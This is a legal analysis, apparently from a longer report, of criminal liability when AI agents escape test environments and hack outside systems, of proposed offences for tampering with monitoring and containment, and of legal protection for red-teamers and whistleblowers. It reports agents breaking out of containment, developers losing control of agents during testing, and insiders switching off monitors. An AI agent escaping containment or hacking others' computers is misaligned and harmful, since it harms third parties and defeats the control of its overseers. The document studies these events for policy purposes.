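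California's case is the most detailed. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them without enough supervision, in an environment they could exploit. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly reported 27 such incidents, according to YAC News. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified.

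Bonta can win on public nuisance without proving that anyone meant the agents to break in. He seeks a penalty of only $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, so the money matters much less than the order he seeks requiring OpenAI to change its practices.

Prosecutors could learn more from the non-profit group's lawsuit, although it too is civil. It relies on section 502 of California's Penal Code, a computer-crime law that also allows private claims. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) points out that laws of this kind usually depend on what the defendant intended or knew, which is hard to prove against a company unaware of its agent's actions. A civil court may therefore have to decide what OpenAI "knew" before any criminal court does.

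### Did anyone intend the break-in?

Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) considers who is criminally liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) when an AI agent hacks a computer. Someone who tells an agent to break into a company is guilty in the ordinary way, because the agent is his instrument. Liability is less certain for someone who gives vague instructions to an agent he knows to be a capable hacker. The law firm thinks a court might ask whether the break-in was foreseeable enough for his conduct to count as knowing. If the agent does something neither its developer nor its operator could have anticipated, criminal intent is much harder to prove. The firm knew of no case on criminal CFAA liability for autonomous hacking.

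OpenAI's test doesn't fit neatly into any of these. OpenAI clearly asked for working attacks, but it wanted them kept inside the test. Foreseeability is also a poor substitute for intention, since a driver who looks at his phone can foresee an accident without intending one. The CFAA's access offence requires intentional access, so a prosecutor who proves only that OpenAI should have foreseen the break-in has proved negligence rather than the offence.

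Cohen and colleagues rely on two older cases in which software did more than its owner wanted. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program spread across university, government and military computers and caused damage without further direction from him. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a civil case, a court found that the plaintiff had adequately alleged intent where a remote software update caused damage that the manufacturer had not intended. But Morris wrote his program to get into other people's computers, and Porsche meant to send its update to the cars, so both intended the access, though not the damage. OpenAI did not intend the access either, so neither case supplies the missing intent.

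The same difficulty affects recklessness. Cohen and colleagues argue that a company could be liable under section 1030(a)(5)(B) if it gave a highly capable model the task of exploiting software flaws, disabled its safeguards and left it some connection to the outside. Their account of recklessness is persuasive, but under that offence recklessness is enough only for the damage. They do not address the requirement that the break-in itself be intentional.

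The gap remains even if the agent is treated as a tool. Suppose a man drills into his own wall, knowing that it is thin, and breaks through into his neighbour's flat. The drill is his tool and he made the hole, but he did not mean to enter the flat. In English law he can be convicted of criminal damage, because recklessness about the damage is enough, but not of an offence of intentionally entering the flat.

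President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 directs the attorney general to give priority to CFAA cases against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". Alston & Bird reads the order as a sign of more enforcement, not an extension of the statute. Cohen and colleagues suggest that companies may now face criminal exposure that did not exist a few months earlier, but Alston & Bird's reading is better because the order doesn't change the elements of the offence.

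British law requires less intention, since recklessness about the harm is enough under sections 3 and 3ZA of the Computer Misuse Act. But the person must also know that his own act is unauthorised, and an engineer who starts an approved test on his employer's computers has permission for that act. The AI system carried out the unauthorised acts later, on other people's computers, without any human acting.

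### What earlier incidents change

Wilful blindness can count as knowledge, so a developer cannot rely on having refused to look. Alston & Bird add that a prosecutor's case is stronger if the operator ignored earlier warnings, disabled safety controls or failed to respond to repeated signs of trouble.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the warning signs. Either is enough for a nuisance claim, but the difference matters in a criminal trial. An engineer who understood an alert and decided to let the test run was aware of a risk. If the alert sat unread among thousands of others, nobody was aware of the risk, and OpenAI at worst monitored its agents badly. It would not be wilfully blind if it had meant to find out and failed.

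IBTimes UK notes that the 80 incidents are cases that OpenAI itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. No one has said how many tests they came from. Eighty escapes in a hundred tests would make another close to certain, but 80 in a million would not. Either rate could help to prove recklessness by showing that OpenAI was aware of a risk, but it would not show that anyone intended the next break-in.

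Even so, ignorance of the risk has become a weaker excuse for developers since July. In the spring, Anthropic could plausibly say that nobody had thought to check whether a test environment was really offline. A developer that says the same about a test in 2027 will have to explain why it did not know about the Hugging Face incident. If a legislature created an offence based on recklessness or gross negligence, prosecutors would rely first on the 2026 incidents to show that a developer knew or should have known of the risk.

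Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to reduce a model's safeguards, including the risks considered, the containment measures relied on and the people who approved it. They expect the record to help a company defend itself against an accusation of recklessness. It could also hurt the company, because a memo that lists the danger of escape proves that its author knew about it. Such memos are still worth writing, though this risk is a reason to read them carefully before signing.

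### Whose mind is the company's?

Like an AI model, a company has no mind of its own, so the law attributes to it the mental state of its staff. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) compares the American and English rules for doing this. American law holds a company responsible for what employees do within the scope of their employment and for the company's benefit. English law holds it responsible if the person who acted was a senior manager acting within the scope of their authority. Under either rule, a prosecutor still needs a human being with a guilty mind, so if no engineer at OpenAI committed an offence, there is no guilt to attribute to the company.

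The law professor Mihailis Diamantis would solve this by extending the American rule to software. If a company controls an AI system and benefits from what it does, the system's conduct would count as the company's, much as an employee's would. Courts would infer the guilty mind from patterns of harmful conduct.

Slabe calls this elegant but has three objections. It ignores how careful the company was, so a developer with excellent safeguards would be as guilty as one with none. A pattern of conduct may be hard to prove, and the investigation would be complex and expensive. Prosecutors would still have to fit the behaviour of an AI system into the definition of a crime written for people. The first objection is the most serious, because a company that gains nothing legally from its safeguards has less reason to pay for them.

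Civil law has moved faster than criminal law. Alston & Bird describe a recent California law that generally stops a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding liability solely because the system acted autonomously. The law removes that defence but doesn't establish intent, and it has no effect on federal criminal law.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing on 30 September that it is hard under present law to hold anyone responsible for hacking by an AI agent when no human intended it, according to 葉's *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. The next day Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act to fill this gap. The bill would extend the CFAA to the operators and developers of AI agents.

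The part on developers is clearer. As MeriTalk describes it, a developer would be criminally and civilly liable for failing to implement reasonable safeguards against hacking when it knew, or had reason to know, of an agent's hacking capabilities. The prosecution would have to show that the developer knew or should have known what the agent could do, but not that anyone intended or expected a break-in. OpenAI had rated its models as highly capable and was testing their hacking ability, so its own documents would provide most of the evidence of that knowledge. The trial would be about whether the safeguards were reasonable.

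A developer that tests its models for hacking ability gains knowledge that can be used to convict it. If the bill required actual knowledge, a cynical company would do better not to test. The words "had reason to know" remove that incentive, because not knowing what a leading model can do would itself be unreasonable. But they could also make ordinary carelessness enough for a crime. Italy's offence of omitting safety measures requires at least gross negligence, and the *Model Penal Code* requires a gross deviation from proper conduct. Murphy wants the heads of AI companies to "face prison time", which is a severe penalty for misjudging what counts as a reasonable safeguard.

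Hawley described a narrower offence before the announcement. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that he wanted prosecutors to be able to charge companies that know their agents are capable of criminal conduct and fail to create reasonable safeguards. Whether "reason to know" is enough therefore matters, particularly to a small developer that has never tested its agent for hacking.

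The rule for operators is less clear because the sources describe it differently. MeriTalk describes liability for those who "knowingly run an AI agent that recklessly causes computer hacking damage or loss". Hawley wrote of users who deploy agents "in a reckless way". 葉 describes operators who know that their agent will recklessly cause such damage.

Suppose a hospital manager uses an agent to chase unpaid insurance claims, and it breaks into an insurer's database. The manager is innocent if the offence requires him to have known that the agent would do this. If reckless deployment is enough, he is guilty only if he saw a serious risk and took it anyway. On MeriTalk's wording, "recklessly" seems to describe the agent, which has no state of mind to be reckless with. A court might then ask only whether the manager knew he was running an agent, and convict him for using ordinary office software.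 The drafters presumably don't want that, and they could avoid it by making "recklessly" describe the person.

The bill would also let the federal and state attorneys general sue to stop operators and developers who commit, attempt or conspire to commit a hacking offence. This may be the most practical part for an AI company, because a judge could stop a dangerous test without waiting for proof of guilt.

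The bill has support from both parties but uncertain prospects. Krishnan (2026) notes in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that Hawley's position is at odds with the White House and much of his own party, and that the September hearing ended without agreement on what to do next. The bill had apparently not passed by 9 November, when Dickinson Wright described what would happen if it did.

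### Shutdown controls and bans on development

Senator Ruben Gallego complained at the same hearing that the industry has no universal "kill switch". A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require shutdown controls, but a duty to have a control does not by itself ban people from disabling it. For example, a rule that every lift must have an emergency brake applies to whoever is responsible for the lift. An engineer who disconnects the brake breaks that rule only if it also covers him. Otherwise, to punish him, the legislature has to add an offence of interference, as the British Parliament did for safety equipment in factories.

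A statute requiring a shutdown control for certain models would still make such an offence easier to draft. An offence of tampering with "a required shutdown control" would then refer to something definite, unlike the charges in the American diesel cases.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and the British Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill would instead criminalise development itself. This almost entirely avoids the problem of the guilty mind, because a company that doesn't know its agents have escaped will almost certainly know that it is training a model. The difficulty is then to define the forbidden system so that a developer can know before training begins whether the result will fall within the definition.

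A ban on development is also a poor replacement for a tampering offence. It would criminalise developers no matter how well they contained their models. For models that remained lawful, it would leave open whether an administrator who switches off the monitoring commits an offence. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on models that companies were competing to build and that no law prohibited.

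### An offence of failing to prevent harm

Slabe proposes a new offence for companies, based on the British offence of failing to prevent fraud in section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. Under that section, a large organisation is guilty if someone associated with it commits fraud intending to benefit it, unless the organisation proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. The prosecution does not have to prove that the organisation's managers knew of the fraud.

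As it stands, the British offence could not apply to an AI agent, because it requires somebody to have committed a fraud, and fraud requires a guilty mind. Slabe therefore drops the requirement of an underlying crime. The prosecution would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a statutory threshold, and that the defendant developed and deployed the system. Deployment would include internal use, so OpenAI could not avoid liability by arguing that its research model was unreleased. The company would have a defence if it proved that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence.

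He describes this as a negligence offence with the burden of proof reversed. The reversal is easier to defend here than in most criminal cases. The company has the logs, the risk assessments and the engineers who understand them, so an outsider would struggle to prove what it had failed to do. The defendant is also a company, so nobody could be imprisoned on evenly balanced evidence.

The obvious objection is that a developer could be punished for behaviour that nobody could have foreseen. Models do unexpected things, and almost any precaution looks obvious after an escape. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a non-profit that studies AI models, told the September hearing that agents work so fast and in such volume that detailed human supervision is often impossible. Companies rely on other AI systems to monitor them. A jury would have to decide whether a failed automated monitor had been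 reasonable, with no long-established standard to compare it with.

Slabe agrees that strict criminal liability would be wrong and would deter valuable work. He relies instead on the defence, under which a careful company could avoid conviction by presenting evidence of its care. This is a good answer if courts judge the precautions by what the company could have known at the time, but it is less comforting to a developer that has to prove, after a disaster, that it did everything it reasonably could.

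The objection is also weaker for the incidents that have happened. Nobody needed to predict the agents' strategy to see that a shared, misconfigured service was a weak point in a test of hacking ability. Anthropic did not need to understand its models' reasoning to check whether the test environment was connected to the internet. In both cases a court could have concentrated on the network rather than on how the model worked. The hard case would be a model that escaped from a well-built environment by a method no expert had thought possible, and the defence ought to succeed there.

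Slabe's proposal also has weaknesses, starting with its requirement that harm exceed a threshold. A high threshold would exclude even the Hugging Face attack if the damage was cheap to repair, however dangerous the agents were, while a low one would allow prosecutions for trivial nuisances. The words "developed and deployed" also seem to leave out a company that runs an agent it bought from someone else, whereas the Hawley–Murphy bill would cover that company as an operator.

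His proposed offence would do nothing about insiders. If an administrator secretly switched off the monitoring and the model then escaped and caused harm, the employer could defend itself by showing that it had sensible rules and that the administrator had broken them. The administrator could not be charged with the new offence, because it applies only to companies.

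## Protecting researchers, testers and whistleblowers

A safety tester often does on purpose what a tampering offence forbids. She tries to get past a chatbot's refusals to learn whether they hold. She downloads a published model and trains the refusals out to measure how dangerous it could become. She may switch off part of a developer's monitoring to see how long the staff take to notice. A saboteur would intend the same acts, so requiring intention does not distinguish testers from saboteurs. They differ in motive and in how much care they take, but criminal offences usually ignore motive.

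Many testers, such as engineers whose employer has approved a test, commit no offence under a law that covers only unauthorised acts. But Italy's offence of altering high-risk systems does not mention permission, and outsiders often test a product without asking because they expect the company to refuse. Lawmakers and prosecutors have four main ways of protecting such people, which differ in who decides that a tester is protected, and when.

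| Technique | Example | Who decides, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutorial restraint | The US Justice Department's 2022 policy | A federal prosecutor, after the research |
| Statutory defence | Britain's promised reform of the Computer Misuse Act | A court, after prosecutors have charged her |
| Exemption on conditions | Portugal's 2025 law | The researcher can check the conditions beforehand; a court decides any dispute |
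| Authorised testers | Britain's scheme for testing AI models for child abuse imagery | A minister, before the test |

### The American promise not to prosecute

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. Under the definition in its announcement, the researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith, and must work in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public. She must also use what she learns primarily to make that kind of device or service, or its users, safer or more secure. Looking for flaws in order to extort money from the owners does not qualify, even if the person doing it calls it research.

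The conditions suit ordinary security research better than AI safety research. A prompt that makes a model reveal another customer's files exposes a security flaw in the usual sense, but it is less clear that a prompt producing a biased answer or instructions for a weapon does. The third condition mentions safety, but it concerns how researchers use their results, not which flaws they may look for.

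The policy still appears to be in force. The CyberUp Campaign, a British coalition that wants to reform the Computer Misuse Act, cited it in January 2026 as evidence that the United States has an established legal framework for researchers. That description is generous, because the department can withdraw the policy without asking Congress. The department changed course on diesel tampering by internal memo, and a later administration could do the same with this policy. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring a federal charge, so a researcher who relies on the policy also depends on the department's future leaders to keep it.

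A defendant cannot enforce the policy in court, because the department's instructions to its prosecutors give defendants no rights. State prosecutors can ignore the policy and bring charges under their own computer-crime laws.

The policy does not bind private companies either. The CFAA lets victims sue for compensation under certain conditions, such as a loss of at least $5,000, and the Justice Department cannot waive that right for them. In 2023 X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, partly under the CFAA, over its research into hate speech on the platform. A federal judge dismissed the suit in March 2024, but by then the group had spent nearly eight months defending itself. The prospect of such a suit may deter a university researcher without a legal budget more than the remote chance of prosecution does.

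### Britain's promised defence

The Computer Misuse Act criminalises unauthorised access whatever the reason for it. According to Computing's *Government to reform Computer Misuse Act* (2025), the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said on 3 December 2025 that the government would add a statutory defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities, provided they comply with certain safeguards.

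Members of both Houses of Parliament pressed for a change before the pledge and continued to do so after it. TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026) records a Conservative opposition proposal in February 2026 that would have required the government to review the need for a defence within 12 months. In May, the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for legislation, included the reform in the National Security Bill. Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill* reports that the bill would also give the police new powers, including orders to control the behaviour of cyber criminals.

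On 3 December 2026, exactly a year after Jarvis's pledge, the government had still not published a clause. Martin (2026), in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*, described the bill as "forthcoming" that day, and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms* noted that the government had given no timetable.

The CyberUp Campaign's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill submission* (2026) contains the campaign's own draft of two separate changes to the Act.

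One proposal would narrow the definition of unauthorised access to exclude cases where the person reasonably believed that the owner would have consented, had the owner known about the access and the reasons for it. Mr Justice Jack asked a similar question in *Lennon* when he considered what answer the sender of the emails would have expected if he had asked first. Because this test is part of the definition, the prosecution would have to show that the researcher had no such belief. But the test would help her least when the developer does not want scrutiny. If the terms of service forbid jailbreaking, she can hardly claim to believe that the developer would have agreed.

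In that situation she would need the other change, a defence for actions that were necessary to detect or prevent crime, or "justified as being in the public interest". She would have to prove that her actions qualified. The defence would apply to the impairment offence in section 3 as well as the access offence, so it could protect a tester who switched off a monitor. CyberUp's draft does not extend it to section 3ZA, the offence of causing or risking serious damage, which carries up to life in prison. Someone who deliberately weakens the containment of a dangerous model to see what happens could therefore have a defence to the lesser charge but not to the section 3ZA charge.

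"Public interest" is a vague phrase to stand trial on. CyberUp offers four principles to guide the courts, which Computer Weekly's *CyberUK 2026* (2026) summarises as follows:

- Harm versus benefit: the benefits of the activity must outweigh the potential harms.
- Proportionality: the researcher must take all reasonable steps to minimise the risks.
- Intent: she must act honestly and sincerely, and direct her work towards improving security.
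- Competence: her qualifications and professional memberships should show that she is equipped to do the work.

None of the four principles appears in the draft clauses, so a court would not have to follow them. They are sensible, but harm and benefit are hard to weigh for AI because a published jailbreak helps others attack the system as well as helping the developer repair it. Proportionality is the more useful principle, because a court can check whether the tester worked in a sealed environment and told the developer before the public.

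### How many people the British plan would protect

The government seems to have a much narrower defence in mind. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* draws on interviews in May 2026 with several people whom officials had briefed on the proposals. They said the defence would cover only scanning internet-connected systems, which commercial services already do continuously from abroad. A researcher would have to stop as soon as she identified a vulnerability, without confirming that it was real. She would also have to do the work herself rather than direct a colleague to do it.

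To use the defence, a researcher would also have to be a British national accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council, the only body that can award chartered status in the profession. Officials told The Record's sources that about 300 people hold this accreditation, or 0.4% of the sector's nearly 70,000 workers. Jen Ellis, a policy consultant who advises the government, praised officials for consulting researchers but said that tying the defence to professional status would "criminalise the individual, not the act". The requirement could exclude academics, hobbyists and bug bounty hunters, even though they find a significant share of the flaws that researchers report.

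The Home Office replied that the bill "will balance supporting legitimate research with protecting national security" and that it was still refining the proposal. The department did not dispute any of the reported limits. The sources were anonymous and the government may still relax the limits, so the final clause could be quite different.

The Record also reports that the government seems to worry that a broad defence would give malicious people legal cover. Patrick Vallance recommended a public-interest defence when he was the government's chief scientific adviser, but as science minister he opposed amendments in January 2025, warning of loopholes for criminals and damage to police investigations. The worry has some basis, because an intruder caught early in an attack on a computer network looks much like a researcher. But if the defendant has to prove the defence, it is unlikely to help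 an intruder who kept no notes, sent the owner no report and had drafted a ransom demand.

Campaigners reply that other countries protect researchers and still convict criminals, but Germany is one of their weaker examples. The Record's industry sources list Germany among countries with less restrictive laws, yet the CyberUp Campaign's submission describes Germany as still drafting its reform, and the German courts made the Modern Solution programmer's conviction final in 2025.

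The reported plan would achieve almost nothing for AI safety research. A person who tests a chatbot's refusals sends it prompts and reads the answers rather than scanning anything. Because models respond inconsistently, she has to repeat a successful prompt to find out whether the weakness is real. The rule that researchers must conduct tests themselves is awkward too. Testers increasingly use AI agents to look for flaws, and the proposals reportedly do not address whether an accredited researcher who runs an agent is conducting the test herself.

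Until Parliament acts, British researchers have to rely on prosecutors' judgment, much as American ones do. One researcher who had accessed a criminal's network during an investigation told a senior police officer about it and was told not to worry, because the Crown Prosecution Service would consider the public interest. The officer was probably right, but researchers told The Record that nobody can buy professional insurance based on that assurance.

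### Portugal's conditions

Portugal amended its cybercrime law in December 2025 through Decreto-Lei 125/2025, which also implements the EU's rules on network security. The amendment created an exemption for researchers, covering conduct that would otherwise be illegal access to a system or illegal interception of data. Researchers do not need the owner's permission or a professional qualification, but they must keep to a list of conditions.

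The researcher's only purpose must be to find vulnerabilities and contribute to security, and she must report what she finds immediately. Computer Weekly reports that she may not use harmful methods, such as installing malware or flooding a system with traffic, and that she must respect the integrity of any data she sees and delete it within 10 days of the problem being solved. The decree also forbids her to seek any financial gain beyond her normal pay, which separates her from someone who offers to sell the owner the details.

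The main advantage of these conditions over a public-interest defence is that a researcher can check most of them before she starts, and nobody has to weigh benefits against harms afterwards. They would have given the programmer in the German Modern Solution case a real chance of avoiding conviction. He would have had to show that he looked no further than necessary, told the company at once and deleted his screenshots in time, which are all questions of fact a court can answer.

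A list written for ordinary software fits AI less well. Developers can usually repair a software flaw, and the repair starts the 10-day period for deleting data. They rarely fix a jailbreak so completely, because a reworded prompt may still work, so a researcher could be unsure for months whether the period had begun. She also needs to keep the model's answers if she wants other scientists to check her results.

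The more serious limit is that Portugal's exemption covers access and interception but not interference. A tester who jailbreaks a chatbot might be able to rely on the exemption if a Portuguese court regarded a weak refusal as a vulnerability, but a tester who switches off a monitor or opens a blocked connection could not. A tampering offence would criminalise interference, so it would need a wider exemption than Portugal's.

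### Authorising testers in advance

Some tests are criminal because of what they produce. In Britain it is an offence to make an indecent image of a child, including a computer-generated one that looks like a photograph. A developer that tests whether its image model will produce such material therefore risks committing the offence if the model does so. This discourages testing, and the model may go on sale without the developer knowing whether it can produce these images.

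In November 2025 the government proposed an amendment to the bill that became the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The amendment would let ministers designate AI developers and child-protection organisations as authorised testers. One likely candidate was the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds child abuse images online and has them removed. The government also wanted the tests to cover extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. It said it would bring together experts to design safeguards for the testers' welfare and the security of the material.

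Advance authorisation gives the most certainty of the four techniques. A designated tester knows before starting that the work is lawful, and so does the colleague who supplies the computer. This technique suits work too dangerous to leave open to anyone who believes they are acting in the public interest. A government could also use it for testing whether a model capable of serious cyberattacks can get out of its test environment, by naming the organisations that may run the tests.

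The drawback is that ministers choose the testers, so a small research group with an unpopular hypothesis, or one that has embarrassed the government, may never get on the list. Curious people outside the industry find many software flaws, and a designation scheme excludes them. Authorisation also covers only the offences listed in it. An organisation allowed to generate illegal images for a test would not also be allowed to enter a developer's servers, so it would still need the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model.

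### What developers have promised

A developer can protect researchers without new legislation, because its permission makes access lawful under most computer-misuse laws. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that the large AI companies publicly give this permission to researchers, including those who do red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). They found that terms of service written to stop misuse also deterred independent safety research, because a researcher who probed a model's refusals could lose her account or face a lawsuit.

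They asked companies to promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows accepted rules for disclosing vulnerabilities (a legal safe harbour), and not to suspend the accounts of the researchers who do it (a technical safe harbour). The second promise is more unusual and arguably more valuable, because a company can suspend an account without going to court, and the suspension ends the research the same day. The Register of Copyrights made a similar point later that year, when she recommended refusing AI researchers an exemption.

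A company might reasonably fear that criminals would claim to be researchers to keep their accounts. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the company could let a trusted third party, such as a university, vet applicants, or offer an independent appeal to people whose accounts it suspends. This would also prevent the company from admitting only the researchers it likes.

Developers have mostly offered something more limited. In August 2024 Anthropic announced an invitation-only programme with rewards of up to $15,000 for jailbreaks that work across many kinds of dangerous question. In July 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person who could bypass its ChatGPT agent's safeguards on ten questions about biological and chemical weapons. Researchers had to apply, and those accepted had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts and findings.

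These programmes clearly authorise their participants, which would matter a good deal if a court decided that jailbreaking is hacking. But the company chooses the participants, the model and the questions, and OpenAI could also prevent participants from publishing. The programmes give no added protection to a researcher who wants to study a weakness the company has not asked about.

A developer's promise cannot protect a researcher from everyone who might take action against her. The developer can consent to tests of its own model, but not to an attack on another firm's computers if the model escapes during a test. A safety law could also apply even if the developer has consented.

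### The whistleblower who copies the logs

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer discovers that the monitoring on a dangerous model has been failing for weeks. She tells her managers, who do nothing. She copies the logs to prove the failure and sends them to a public authority.

In the United States, *Van Buren* would probably protect her from the access offence if her job allowed her to open the logs. Trade-secret law is a greater worry, because logs can reveal how a model works. Section 1833(b) of Title 18 gives her some immunity if she discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, but not if she goes to a newspaper. The immunity is for disclosure, so a court might have to decide whether it also covers copying the logs beforehand. It may also not apply if she is reporting only that a developer's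 monitoring failed, since that may not violate any law.

California addresses this last problem in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. The Act forbids developers of the most powerful models to retaliate against staff who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if no rule has been broken. Staff can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power over the matter. But the Act protects only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer from another team who came across the logs might not qualify.

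The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover more workers. It would protect those who report security lapses that could let a foreign entity obtain AI technology, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. A worker who suffered retaliation could get her job back and receive twice her lost pay. Like the Californian law, the bill concerns what an employer may do to her, and it would not give her a defence to a criminal charge.

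British law has the same limitation, and it causes more trouble there. The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers from dismissal and other mistreatment if they reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show, for example, a crime or a danger to health or safety. The protection does not apply if the worker commits an offence by making the disclosure. The Computer Misuse Act treats copying data and reading it as separate kinds of access. If the developer lets its engineers read the logs but forbids them to make copies, an engineer who copies them may commit the section 1 offence. Because the offence would be the copying, not the disclosure, she could in principle keep her employment protection and still be prosecuted.

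CyberUp's draft defence would help her, perhaps unintentionally, because it covers anyone whose actions were justified in the public interest, whether or not they are a security professional. The government's reported plan would not help her, because she did no scanning.

Another British bill deals with lawsuits that powerful people bring to silence their critics. The Ministry of Justice's *New protections will stop powerful figures silencing scrutiny*, from November 2026, explains that the bill would let judges dismiss such claims early when they concern any matter of public interest, and names whistleblowers among those it should protect. The bill could help a whistleblower if a developer sues to keep her quiet, but it would not protect her from prosecution.

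The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive comes closest to addressing the copying itself, and the AI Act extends it to people who report breaches of that Act. A whistleblower is not liable for how she obtained the information unless obtaining it was a "self-standing criminal offence", in which case national law decides. The broader a country's criminal law, the less the directive protects her. If the developer's systems block downloads of the logs and she disables the block to copy them, she has tampered with a containment measure in the ordinary sense of the words. If a specific tampering offence made no exception for her, the directive would no longer protect her from liability for how she got the evidence.

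## Would a new offence add anything?

A new offence would matter most for insiders who weaken a containment measure without breaking anything, and would make almost no difference for intruders. The table below applies existing law to the five test situations. German law represents the continental approach, and the Italian column covers only Article 437-bis, leaving out Italy's ordinary hacking offence.

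| Situation | United States | Britain | Germany | Italy, Article 437-bis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The intruder copies unreleased weights using stolen credentials | Covered: access without authorisation | Covered: unauthorised access | Covered: she overcame password protection | Not covered: she altered nothing |
| The insider switches off monitoring and opens a blocked connection | Doubtful: may not be "damage" | Covered for the monitor; doubtful for the connection | Covered: unlawful alteration of data | Not covered: the model is probably not high-risk |
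| The user talks a chatbot out of a refusal | Doubtful: a refusal may not be a "gate" | Doubtful: limits of the provider's consent unclear | Not covered: an unwritten answer is hardly secured data | Not covered: an ordinary chatbot is not high-risk |
| The modifier removes the refusals from downloaded weights | Not covered: his own computer | Not covered: his own computer | Not covered: his own computer | Not covered, unless he builds the model into a high-risk product |
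| The unaided agent leaves its test environment | Not covered: nobody intended the access | Not covered: no person knowingly did an unauthorised act | Not covered: nobody intended the access | Doubtful: the developer may be liable, but only for a high-risk system |

Some of these gaps may be deliberate or harmless. A developer that publishes its weights has accepted that people will change them, and a legislature may be content to leave those people alone until they hurt somebody. When an AI agent acts without human help, there is no human tamperer, so a tampering offence would not help, however broadly Parliament or Congress drafted it.

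The law's treatment of the insider is harder to defend. He could be guilty in Germany and innocent in the United States for the same act, and the difference would have little to do with the danger he created. Computer-misuse law also does not cover a manager who is entitled to have the monitoring switched off and orders it to save money.

### The argument for relying on existing law

The doubts in the table concern cases that courts have apparently not yet decided. Judges may side with the prosecution, as the American appeals court did in *Thomas*, where the administrator had sabotaged his employer's backups. General words such as "damage" also remain useful as technology changes, while a statute that listed today's monitoring tools and sandboxes could be out of date as soon as developers found another way to contain a model.

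A new offence could even weaken existing ones. If a legislature says that existing law does not cover an insider who disables monitoring, defence lawyers can cite that statement to argue that insiders charged under existing law committed no offence.

Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez say that one option for European states is to continue without specific legislation, as long as people remain accountable for the harm that AI systems do. They also suggest that any new criminal law might be limited to the most serious crimes or to high-risk systems, because broad criminalisation could stifle the development of AI.

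Courts can clarify the existing law only when a case comes before them, and by then the tampering may have caused a disaster. The first insider to be tried would also get the benefit of any doubt about what the law means. For most crimes, these drawbacks are acceptable because waiting keeps the statute book short, but they are less acceptable when a tampered model could disable a hospital.

### The argument for protecting the public

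Liability under computer-misuse law depends on whether the owner agreed to the act, but the people most at risk from an escaped model may have no connection with the owner. Legislatures require saw guards and laboratory airlocks whether or not the owner wants them, and it is hard to see why the controls on a model that can attack a power grid should be left to its owner. An offence based on danger would also let the police act once the controls were disabled, before anyone knew whether the model had escaped.

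A specific offence would also be easier to explain to staff. An engineer who skips an approval may think of it as a disciplinary matter. An employer could explain the offence of "disabling the containment of a dangerous AI system" in one sentence of a training course, whereas explaining the American damage offence requires a lawyer and several court decisions.

This argument for a new offence is much stronger in the United States than in Britain, where section 3ZA of the Computer Misuse Act already covers unauthorised acts that create a significant risk of serious damage. A new British offence would mainly add cases where the risk was smaller or harder to prove, or where the owner had agreed to the tampering, in which case the owner is the obvious person to punish.

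### The argument for duties on developers

Developers decide whether a single administrator can switch off the monitoring. If the software requires a second person's approval, the insider in the test situation cannot complete the act alone, even if the criminal law does not deter him. Prosecuting him afterwards would not recover the model. A duty to contain dangerous models would also apply to the manager who ordered the monitoring off and to the developer whose agents broke out without help, which is why the Hawley–Murphy bill concentrates on safeguards.

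Fiorinelli and Zucca (2025), in *Regulating AI to Combat Tech-Crimes*, make a similar argument about people who use generative AI to commit crimes. They observe that neither European cybercrime legislation nor the AI Act directly addresses this misuse. They want preventive measures to complement prosecution because AI lets people with little technical skill commit computer crimes, and they examine both legal duties on providers and voluntary measures.

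Their reasoning applies better to users who jailbreak a system than to insiders. A popular chatbot may have millions of users but only one provider, so regulating the provider is far more practical than prosecuting users. But relatively few people can switch off a laboratory's monitoring, and the laboratory knows who they are.

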